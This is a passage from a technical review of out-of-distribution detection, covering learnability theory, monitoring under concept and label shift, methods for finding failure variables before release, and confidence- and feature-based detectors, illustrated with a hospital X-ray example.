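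This improvement depends on knowing where the OOD inputs lie. If they followed $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, ranking larger numbers as more unusual would give an AUROC of 0.079, while the exact density would still give 0.855. Density is therefore a reasonable choice when the direction of the shift is unknown, as long as nobody mistakes it for the probability that an input is OOD.

### Density depends on the units

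Density also depends on the scale used to record a measurement. Suppose the brightness $b$ of the training images runs from 0 to 1 and has density $2b$, so brighter images are more typical. An image with $b = 0.1$ has a density of 0.2, and one with $b = 0.9$ has a density of 1.8.

If engineers store $b^4$ instead, they lose no information, but the density of the stored number $v$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$. The dark image now has a density of 50 and the bright one about 0.62. A detector that flagged the dark image before would now rate it as the more normal of the two. (With $b^2$, every image would have the same density.)

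The ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$ does not have this problem. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot move an input from outside the training support to inside it. If OOD inputs always fall outside, their true training density is zero in any coordinates, and a detector with the exact density would separate them perfectly. The main example involves generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had given higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models, since they would never expect the animals-and-vehicles distribution to produce a house number.

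The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do not, and admit that this cannot be tested. The assumption is plausible for house numbers, but much less so for two scanners that image the same kinds of patients.

Even without overlap, a very small error in the estimated density can ruin detection. Zhang and colleagues imagine a training distribution spread evenly over a million inputs, and 100 other inputs that are OOD. A model that assigned 0.01% of the total probability to those 100 inputs, split evenly, would give each of them a higher probability than any training input. Its average log-probability on in-distribution data would fall only from $-13.8155$ to $-13.8156$, so developers who checked the model only on held-out training data would be very unlikely to notice.

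### Can a detector learn from training data alone?

Detection might still be possible if an algorithm could learn to separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs using enough ID examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this would work for inputs from new classes. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ID data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error that its family of detectors allows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, whatever the share $\alpha$ of OOD inputs.

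They prove that detection is not learnable if any pair of distributions is possible. The proof uses a necessary condition on the lowest achievable errors:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

$R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are a detector's error rates on ID and OOD inputs, $R^{\alpha}$ is their weighted average, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest value over all detectors $h$ in the family. The condition requires that a single detector in the family can come close to both the family's lowest error rate on ID inputs and its lowest error rate on OOD inputs.

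The two dice violate this condition. Accepting every roll gives no errors on the fair die, and flagging every roll gives none on the die that always shows six, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single detector must either accept sixes, with an average error of $\alpha$, or flag them, with an average error of $(1-\alpha)/6$. Flagging sixes is better only if more than one roll in seven comes from the loaded die. Rolls of the fair die carry no information about that share, so an algorithm that learns from them alone cannot always make the right choice.

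Fang and colleagues prove that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for families of detectors with a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures a family's flexibility, and a finite value normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

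Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. There are $256^{10{,}000}$ possible images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and a hospital will only ever collect a tiny fraction of them.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer paper by the same group, proves similar limits for AUROC. AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, so not knowing how common OOD inputs will be is only part of the difficulty. The group also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when OOD images differ clearly from the training images in both class and style. They conclude that researchers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

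### Assumptions that make detection learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) begins with an even stronger negative result. Even if the algorithm can choose any detector and the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 5% of a hospital's images come from the second scanner, this bound is 4.75%, while accepting every image gives an error of 5%. The bound is this high because any finite set of training images is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an algorithm that avoids accepting OOD inputs under all of them must also flag many ordinary inputs.

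Detection is learnable under some extra assumptions. The strongest guarantee is uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every distribution the assumptions allow. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm will eventually collect enough data, but nobody can say beforehand how much it will need.

The most intuitive assumption is a known minimum distance $\tau$ between the supports of the training and OOD distributions. An algorithm can then draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accept only inputs inside a ball. It never accepts an OOD input, and as training examples accumulate, the balls cover nearly all of the training distribution. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable, and it becomes uniformly learnable if the training support also has a known maximum width.

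Without a minimum distance between the supports, detection is still learnable if the supports don't overlap and either distribution has a density that changes gradually, at a rate with a known limit (Hölder continuity). If the training density changes gradually, it must be low near the edge of its support, so an algorithm can estimate the density and accept only the regions where it is high. Low density can therefore be a sound basis for detection under these assumptions. A known maximum width again makes detection uniformly learnable.

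Garov and Chaudhuri also consider convex training supports, which have no dents or holes. Their algorithm accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training examples. This works when each input consists of a single measurement but can fail when there are two or more. If almost all the probability lies exactly on the edge of a circle, the hull of any finite sample misses nearly all of that probability. Requiring the training distribution to have a density rules this case out, but detection is then only non-uniformly learnable.

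Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that these results may help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, since the datasets may happen to meet such assumptions. The results are harder to apply in the hospital, where the staff would need to know $\tau$ before seeing any image from the second scanner. Images of two patients from the same scanner may also differ in more pixels than images of one patient from both scanners. Covering the training distribution with balls can also take an enormous number of examples, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of measurements.

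### A change in the right answers

Under concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, as when doctors adopt stricter criteria for pneumonia. If $P(x)$ stays the same, anything a program computes from the inputs alone has the same distribution as before, however many inputs it uses. This includes the model's features, confidence and answers.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, demonstrated this with TabPFN, a model that classifies rows of data using labelled rows supplied with them. They swapped the classes in the test data and left the inputs unchanged. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across ten datasets. Their monitor, CALD, checks unlabelled batches for harmful shifts. On nine of the datasets, its AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 98 points and the AUROC remained at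 0.56.

The exception was Covertype, where the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues explain that sampling the test data by class had slightly changed the inputs, and that the monitor had detected this change. Similarly, if a hospital adopted new diagnostic criteria and new imaging settings at the same time, a monitor might raise an alarm because of the settings rather than the criteria.

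The result follows from the definition of the shift, so it doesn't matter much here that each test used only two random seeds, or that swapping the classes is far more drastic than most real changes.

Label shift is different because changing the class proportions usually changes the mix of inputs too. When Nguyen and colleagues changed these proportions, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the ten datasets. It failed to detect the change on two datasets whose classes had very similar inputs, so even a large change in proportions barely altered $P(x)$.

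A monitor without labels also can't reliably tell a harmful shift in the inputs from a benign one. Nguyen and colleagues show that the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves onto inputs that the model gets wrong, and identifying those inputs requires correct labels. The hospital therefore needs doctors to read some recent images independently, even if its detector has raised no alarms for months.

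### What each assumption makes detectable

| What the staff assume | Unknown variables they can then detect | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs lie at least a known distance from all training inputs | Those that alter every affected input a great deal, such as a scanner whose images are far darker than any before | Smaller changes, and changes that produce some familiar-looking images |
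| The distributions don't overlap, and one has a density that changes gradually at a known rate | Those that move inputs just outside the training support | Changes that leave inputs within the support |
| The training inputs fill a convex region and have a density, and changed inputs fall outside that region | Those that push measurements beyond their usual extremes or into unusual combinations outside the region | Unfamiliar inputs in a gap between groups of training inputs |
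| They know roughly how changed inputs will be distributed | Those with the expected effect on the inputs, even if nobody can name the cause | Those with a different effect, such as brighter images when the staff expected darker ones |
| The variable changes the distribution of a statistic they have chosen, and they can collect many affected inputs | Those that alter the overall mix of inputs, such as a change in how common pneumonia is | Changes that leave the statistic's distribution the same |
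| They can get right answers for a representative sample of new inputs | Those that change the right answers or lower the model's accuracy | Effects too small or too rare to show up in the sample |

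## Searching for candidate variables before release

Developers can look for likely defining variables before they release a model, though nobody can guarantee that a detector will catch every changed input. At that stage they have labelled images and time to experiment, which the hospital's staff will mostly lack later. A sensible order is to start with what people already know about the task, then study the model's errors, look for other ways to fit the training data, and finally alter inputs on purpose.

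### Conditions of intended use

Makers of self-driving vehicles start by stating an operational design domain (ODD). The law firm Sidley's briefing *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) defines this as the specific conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to operate. These might include types of road, weather and speed. ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) gives requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of these conditions.

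The developers of the hospital's model could write a similar list, though it would take some experts' time. They would name properties such as the patient's age and the make of scanner, state the allowed values, and check that the held-out images cover them. The list won't protect patients unless someone also checks the conditions after release, and ISO 34503 doesn't cover monitoring.

The list can also omit the variable that matters. Another standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), addresses this. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, for instance because the software misperceives its surroundings, and it calls the conditions that set off such hazards "triggering conditions". It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A draft of the standard labelled the third area "unknown hazardous scenarios" (ISO,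 2021). A scenario is unknown if the designers did not consider it, according to *What Is ISO 21448?*, a web page by the software-safety company Validas.

Developers can estimate how often unforeseen scenarios occur, even though they can't write tests for them. Suppose test vehicles drive a million kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario. A standard statistical rule then gives an upper limit of about three such scenarios per million kilometres, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the test roads are a fair sample of the roads customers will use, so tests in a dry region provide little evidence about how often new hazards occur in snow.

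The latest published edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, although ISO (2026) began studying a new working draft in July 2026. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The part that governs vehicle approval is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The rules require manufacturers to monitor performance after release. Under the draft that Sidley describes, manufacturers must also investigate safety-relevant events and use the results to refine their list of hazards, so regulators do not seem to expect the first list to be complete.

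### Facts that normal inputs should satisfy

Developers can also write down facts about normal inputs and have a program check new inputs against them. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024) did this for German traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*. They trained one network to recognise a sign's type, another its colour and a third its shape, and wrote rules such as "a stop sign must be a red octagon". If the networks classify an image as a blue stop sign, the detector flags it, whatever caused the mismatch. The rules allow only 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of type, colour and shape. When an image satisfies the rules, the detector still computes an OOD score from the three networks' confidence.

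On traffic signs, with unrelated images as the OOD inputs, this detector had an FPR@95 of 0.60%, compared with 2.54% for one that used only the sign classifier's confidence. Most of the gain came from using three networks, since the same networks without the rules reached 0.99%. On photographs of primates, the rules lowered the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.922. The detector was rejecting many in-distribution photographs because a network had misidentified the animal. The model misclassified 46.8% of the rejected in-distribution images, compared with 18.6% of all in-distribution images. If OOD means "an input the model gets wrong", some of those rejections were useful.

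Each new property requires another detector and labels to train it, although Kirchheim and colleagues could take the colour and shape of every sign from traffic regulations. Each extra rule can also make the system reject more normal inputs. This approach misses any unfamiliar input that satisfies the rules. One of their test images did not show a traffic sign, but the networks detected a blue circle and the system accepted it as a "keep left" sign. An X-ray from the hospital's second scanner would show two lungs, a heart and the usual ribs, so it would probably satisfy any rules about anatomy.

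### Groups of errors

Developers may find a variable that nobody wrote down by examining the model's errors. They run the model on labelled held-out images, and an algorithm groups images that have similar features and a high error rate. A person looks at each group and writes a failure pattern, which is a description of inputs on which the model often errs. The developers then collect other images that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. This method requires a labelled dataset large enough to contain many errors, and people need time to look at the groups.

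Two early tools were Spotlight (2021), by d'Eon and colleagues, and Domino (2022), by Eyuboglu and colleagues. Spotlight searches the network's feature space for a compact region with a high average loss. Domino groups images using the correct labels, the predictions of the model being tested, and features from a separate model trained on images and text. Researchers often judged such tools by whether the images in a group seemed to have something in common.

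*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's descriptions were correct. The researchers trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed groups of 20 images to 15 computer-science students. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of failure patterns. The researchers counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on matching images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

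| Source of the images | Correct failure patterns |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Three students saw each group, and all three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups.

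Because these tools look for errors, a description can fit every image they select and still be wrong about what causes the errors. Suppose 1,000 held-out X-rays show a pacemaker and the model misreads 100 of them, the same 10% as for all other X-rays. A tool may pick out 20 of the 100 misread images and show them to a doctor, who will see a pacemaker in each and may conclude that pacemakers confuse the model, although they have no effect on its accuracy. Developers therefore need to test each failure pattern on new images before they act on it or teach it to users.

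This study is small, and its participants were not experts on the images. A radiologist might describe groups of X-rays better than a student describes photographs of broccoli. But even experts can't name a property they can't see, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that some misleading attributes lie in an image's frequencies and are invisible to the human eye. It also notes that a model that fits its training data perfectly makes no training errors to study. Held-out images help only if the variable behaves differently in them than in the training images, and the hospital's held-out images all came from the first scanner.

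A more recent method for text, *UNMASK* (2026), starts with correlations in the training data, so it doesn't need errors. It looks for pairs of a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ such that

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y=y).$$

For example, half of all film reviews in a training set might be positive, but 80% of those that mention the director might be. The model may not use this correlation, because the reviews contain plenty of other evidence. *UNMASK* therefore adds a second stage, a causal test of which attributes the model relies on. Like the grouping of errors, it will miss an attribute that never varies in the training data.

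### Smiling faces and written words

HappyFaces is a set of images made to study shortcuts that always give the right answer in training. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every face that isn't smiling has the word "SAD". A network could learn to classify all the labelled images correctly either by recognising expressions or by reading the words.

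| Image | Answer based on expression | Answer based on the word |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | Happy | Sad |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Sad | Happy |

More labelled images of the first two kinds won't show which rule the developers want, so HappyFaces also includes unlabelled images of all four kinds. The task is to produce both classifiers, so that a person can choose between them by labelling one image of the third or fourth kind. A program that only learned to read the words would be right about every word and half the expressions on a balanced test set. Its average score would be 75%, so only scores above that are evidence of success.

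The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses this example in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He wants a system to produce several candidate meanings of its training labels once it finds that features that used to agree no longer do.

### Training models that disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present an algorithm for finding such candidates, called DivDis. They train one network with several output layers, or heads, which share the rest of the network. Each head gives its own answer. Training minimises

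$$\sum_i C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i.$$

$C_i$ penalises head $i$ for wrong answers on the labelled images. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the answers of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled images, which measures how well one head's answers predict the other's. $R_i$ stops head $i$ from giving nearly the same answer to every unlabelled image, by keeping its mix of answers close to an expected mix. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of $I_{ij}$ and $R_i$.

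Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not be enough, because one head could use the word and the other could give the opposite answer. They would then disagree on every unlabelled image while using the same feature. Penalising mutual information prevents this. If the four kinds of HappyFaces image are equally common, two heads that both use the word have a mutual information of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whether they always agree or always disagree. If one head uses the expression and the other the word, their answers are independent and the mutual information is zero.

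After training, the program ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. The program then keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Each training step takes about twice the usual time and memory. Lee and colleagues needed 16 labels in most of their experiments.

One test of DivDis used photographs of birds in which, during training, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds always over land. The score was the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, while an ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Asking a person to choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule.

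Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a real change of hospital, using 455,954 labelled images of tissue that might contain tumours and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital outside the training set. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods.

The results were weaker on a standard test with photographs of celebrities, where DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when its developers tuned it with labels for the misleading attribute, but 40.6% without those labels. DivDis is therefore more attractive when nobody has named the variable, though its score is still poor.

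DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the variables sometimes conflict, and it works best when they are independent in that data. Suppose expression and word conflict in only 10% of the unlabelled HappyFaces images. The two heads that the developers want, one classifying expression and the other word, then have a mutual information of about 0.37 nats. Training can reduce this further only by making the heads disagree on some images where expression and word agree, and one head must be wrong on each of those images.

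For chest drains, Lee and colleagues' motivating example, the developers would need X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung who had not yet had a drain inserted. They would have to collect images from somewhere that treats patients at an earlier stage, though they would not have to suspect that drains mattered. The hospital's developers can't use DivDis to find the second scanner before release unless they already have images from a scanner like it. Disagreement between models can also be used to monitor new images, but only once the model is in use.

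### Deliberate changes to the inputs

If developers can't collect inputs in which a variable changes, they may be able to create them. In a stress test, they alter one property, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's outputs before and after. They need to know the correct output for the altered input. Digitally removing a chest drain from an image should not affect the diagnosis, so a large drop in the predicted probability of a collapsed lung would be evidence that the model relies on drains.

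In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give examples of what such changes can expose. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown quantities. Each contained exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before answering. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given an expression with none, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" Every example had the same number of unknowns, so the examples didn't show whether the model should always ask a question or ask only when it needed to.

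Another test used a program that controlled a figure in a simulated 3D world. The program earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot demonstrated that order. When Shah and colleagues flipped the program's view upside down, the figure got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the figure followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though the program received its past rewards as an input. Testing only the flipped view would not have revealed that the program had learned to follow the bot accompanying it.

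Sometimes a crude change to the test conditions exposes a variable that nobody had considered. Shah and colleagues trained a program to play a simple game in which the player collects apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. The training games lasted 25 steps and the test games lasted 200. Late in the test games, the monsters were often all gone, but the program kept collecting shields and missed apples that a program trained on longer games would have collected. The longer games thus revealed that the absence of monsters mattered. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

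The developers could therefore run an inexpensive test for the hospital by applying several brightness curves to their existing X-rays, without knowing which scanner might arrive. In the Spanish experiment, the network failed on images from a scanner with a linear response function, and a simulated linear curve might have shown that weakness in advance. Success on simulated images would be weaker evidence than failure, because a real scanner may also differ in noise, sharpness and processing.

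A single test takes little effort, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and some alterations are hard to make realistic. For example, software that paints a drain out of an image may leave traces, and the model may respond to them. Stress tests miss any variable that the developers don't alter, whether deliberately or by accident. They also cannot reveal concept shift, such as a change in diagnostic criteria.

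### Model splintering

HappyFaces and the sphere game are examples of what Armstrong calls model splintering, in which the features or concepts that people used to define a goal or category break down. He calls the task of extending the old concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation". In his AXRP interview, he places these cases on a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in physics that broke older concepts of mass and energy.

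For a classification rule $c$, the idea can be written down simply. Let $E$ be the set of familiar inputs and $E'$ a wider set. The rule splinters if it has two reasonable extensions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, such that

$$c_1(x) = c_2(x) = c(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in E, \qquad c_1(x) \neq c_2(x) \ \text{ for some } x \in E'.$$

The definition needs the word "reasonable" because someone can always invent an extension that treats one new input as an exception. Without that word, every rule would splinter whenever anything new appeared. But the definition gives no exact test for which extensions are reasonable.

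Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with images of either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds of others, such as the upper left curve of one zero. He concludes that the unlabelled data determine which features vary separately, and therefore which extensions are worth considering. If developers haven't collected data in which a variable varies separately from the others, this method won't identify it.

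Some readers object that model splintering merely restates distribution shift. A smiling face with the word "SAD" is already compositionally out-of-distribution, since smiling faces and the word "SAD" both appear in the training data but never together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had also discussed systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and ask people for help. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat even though its features and concepts haven't changed, so "splintering" can be a confusing name for the failure.

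The objection seems largely right for image classifiers, but the idea usefully separates inputs that are only unfamiliar from inputs whose intended answer is unclear. A car in a new colour and a smiling face with the word "SAD" may be equally unfamiliar, but only the face makes it unclear which answer is intended. Asking a person helps only if that person knows the answer. In Armstrong's example, temperature once meant how hot something felt, but the concept has since split into a physical quantity and a sensation. Nobody could tell from the old labels which of the two should apply to a new case.

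The theory doesn't yet predict when extrapolation will work. Armstrong says the theory is general enough to produce toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, and he regards the question of when it works as mainly experimental. In the hospital example, doctors already know what pneumonia looks like on the second scanner's images, so the developers' main difficulty is getting those images before release.

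## Scoring one input at a time

When an X-ray arrives at the hypothetical hospital, nobody yet knows the right diagnosis or has recorded the scanner, so a detector has to compute its OOD score from that one image. Most detectors reuse the classifier, which reduces the image to a few hundred features and then to two outputs. Others use a separate model of what X-rays look like. Both kinds of detector measure a proxy for being out-of-distribution, such as low confidence or unusual features, and fail on inputs where the proxy is misleading.

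### Low confidence

A classifier's last layer gives each class $k$ a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the class that the model chooses:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

A low MSP counts as a sign that the input is OOD. The energy score uses the same logits without forcing them to add up to anything:

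$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

A high energy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. Suppose the hospital's model gives "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" the logits 6 and 1 for one X-ray, and 2 and −3 for another. The MSP is 0.993 for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energies are about −6 and −2, so the energy score ranks the second X-ray as more unusual.

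Both scores come from a model that learned only to choose between its own labels. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about where the input came from, and that either can occur without the other. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from several classes, so a good model should be unsure how to label them. When they compared these ambiguous photographs with photographs of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs, which it labelled as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

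These failures are common in larger models too. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections: new classes, textures and nature photographs. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the energy score and two similar scores, so the detectors accepted most of the OOD images as normal. Bigger models did better, and on the new classes MSP's FPR@95 was 83.2% for one of the smallest networks and 56.2% for the largest.

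Results for text were worse. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an FPR@95 of 95.6% on sentence pairs from image captions and 82.6% on pairs made from Wikipedia questions. But the caption pairs involve the same task as the training data, so BART may have judged many of them correctly, and accepting those would do no harm.

### Distance between features

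The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead of the outputs. Let $r(x)$ be the list of features for input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average list for training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and vary together within a class. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(r(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r(x)-\mu_c).$$

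The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each difference according to how much the features vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to the score, but the same difference in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25.

Features can contain evidence that never reaches the outputs. If the hospital's network has 512 features and a linear last layer, its two logits depend on at most two directions in a 512-dimensional space. The features can change along the other 510 directions without changing the MSP or the energy. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) describes this blind spot and recommends feature-based scores when the evidence lies in those directions. But it found that rare training classes had longer feature vectors than common ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.49 in the cases it plotted.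 A patient with a rare disease could therefore get a high score even though the disease was in the training data.

Features also fail if the network never learned the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested the Mahalanobis score on dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' because training had not required the network to separate the two.

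### A classifier that has seen the unfamiliar images

To find out how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images from the same sources. A real detector never gets examples of the OOD images, so they treat this classifier's AUROC as an upper bound for any score based on those features, though a nonlinear classifier might do better. Even so, the linear classifier could not clearly separate ID from OOD images on difficult OOD collections.

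The remaining gap between the classifier and the Mahalanobis score came largely from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, then recomputed the score. The score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. The improvement did not carry over to other OOD collections. For one network, the 32 combinations that helped most with new classes made textures and nature photographs harder to detect.

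Irrelevant features can greatly weaken a detector. Suppose the 512 features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a new scanner moves one of them by 4. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of about 0.995. The Mahalanobis score adds up squared differences over all 512 features, so an ordinary image scores about 512, give or take 32, and the new scanner adds only 16. The AUROC drops to about 0.64. The staff could easily recover the lost performance if they knew which feature to look at, but they don't.

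Larger models reduce both problems slowly. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on internet-scale data, but the linear classifier's AUROC on its features was still below 0.95 for new classes, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Combining scores didn't reliably help either. Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis score helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

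Another proposal is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, and would vanish with unlimited in-distribution data even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

### When the features already hold the variable

The best defence of these detectors is that they can work when their features already capture the relevant variable, even if nobody has named it. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) state in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector would succeed if its features contained everything needed to separate ID from OOD inputs and it estimated the density of the ID features perfectly.

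The Spanish X-ray experiment and Li and colleagues' results both give the defence some support. In the X-ray experiment, the network's features separated the test images by make of scanner, so a distance score might well have flagged the General Electric images before anyone thought of response functions. Li and colleagues found that models whose earlier training had included the supposedly new classes detected them much better, with little difference in ordinary accuracy.

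But a variable can be present in the features and still go undetected. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measured how a network's internal responses change when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with OOD examples could use these measurements to distinguish OOD from ID inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted to ID data alone matched the classifier.

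*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, sorts such failures by cause. In two of its five tasks, a classifier trained with OOD examples reached an AUROC of about 0.60 and the average detector about 0.52, so the detectors were missing information that the features contained. In the other three tasks, the features limited detection, so a better score would not have helped. This distinction is useful to developers because only the second problem calls for a different network. But the test requires examples of the shift, so developers can't apply it to a variable they haven't imagined.

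Detectors don't always work better on a more accurate classifier. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently, with eight OOD collections. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version (76.2%), then declined very slightly. They found that some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending images, also compress the feature space and so increase the overlap between ID and OOD inputs. No detector was best for every version.

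### A familiar background

A nuisance variable does not affect the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. A detector may accept an OOD input if its nuisance value is familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this with a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They varied how often waterbirds appeared over water and landbirds over land, then tested the energy score on pictures of water or land without birds.

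The FPR@95 on these pictures was 59.9% when the background matched the bird in half of the training images and 74.4% when it matched in 90%. Both figures vary by about 12 points between training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The network labelled an average of 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds, which is clearer evidence of what went wrong.

Ming and colleagues also compared several scores on networks trained with a 70% match. One of these scores, ODIN, is Liang and colleagues' refinement of MSP. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the pixels before computing the score.

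| Score | FPR@95, familiar background without a bird | FPR@95, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% |

The Mahalanobis score was nearly perfect on unrelated images, such as house numbers, but accepted most of the pictures with a familiar background as in-distribution. Testing it only on unrelated images would have been badly misleading.

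Zhang and Ranganath give separate explanations for why output-based and feature-based scores fail. If the network's output depends mostly on the background, an empty lake produces the same confident output as a duck on a lake. A feature-based score can fail even if the output doesn't depend much on the background, because the features still contain information about the background, so an OOD input with a familiar background resembles the training data in most of its features.

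Their remedy for the outputs is to reweight the training examples so that background $z$ and label $y$ become independent:

$$\text{weight}(y,z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

Suppose half of 1,000 training birds are waterbirds and 90% of each type have the matching background. Each of the 450 waterbirds over water gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and each of the 50 waterbirds over land gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so each group counts as 250 birds. In an experiment where 70% of the backgrounds matched, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.821 to 0.869.

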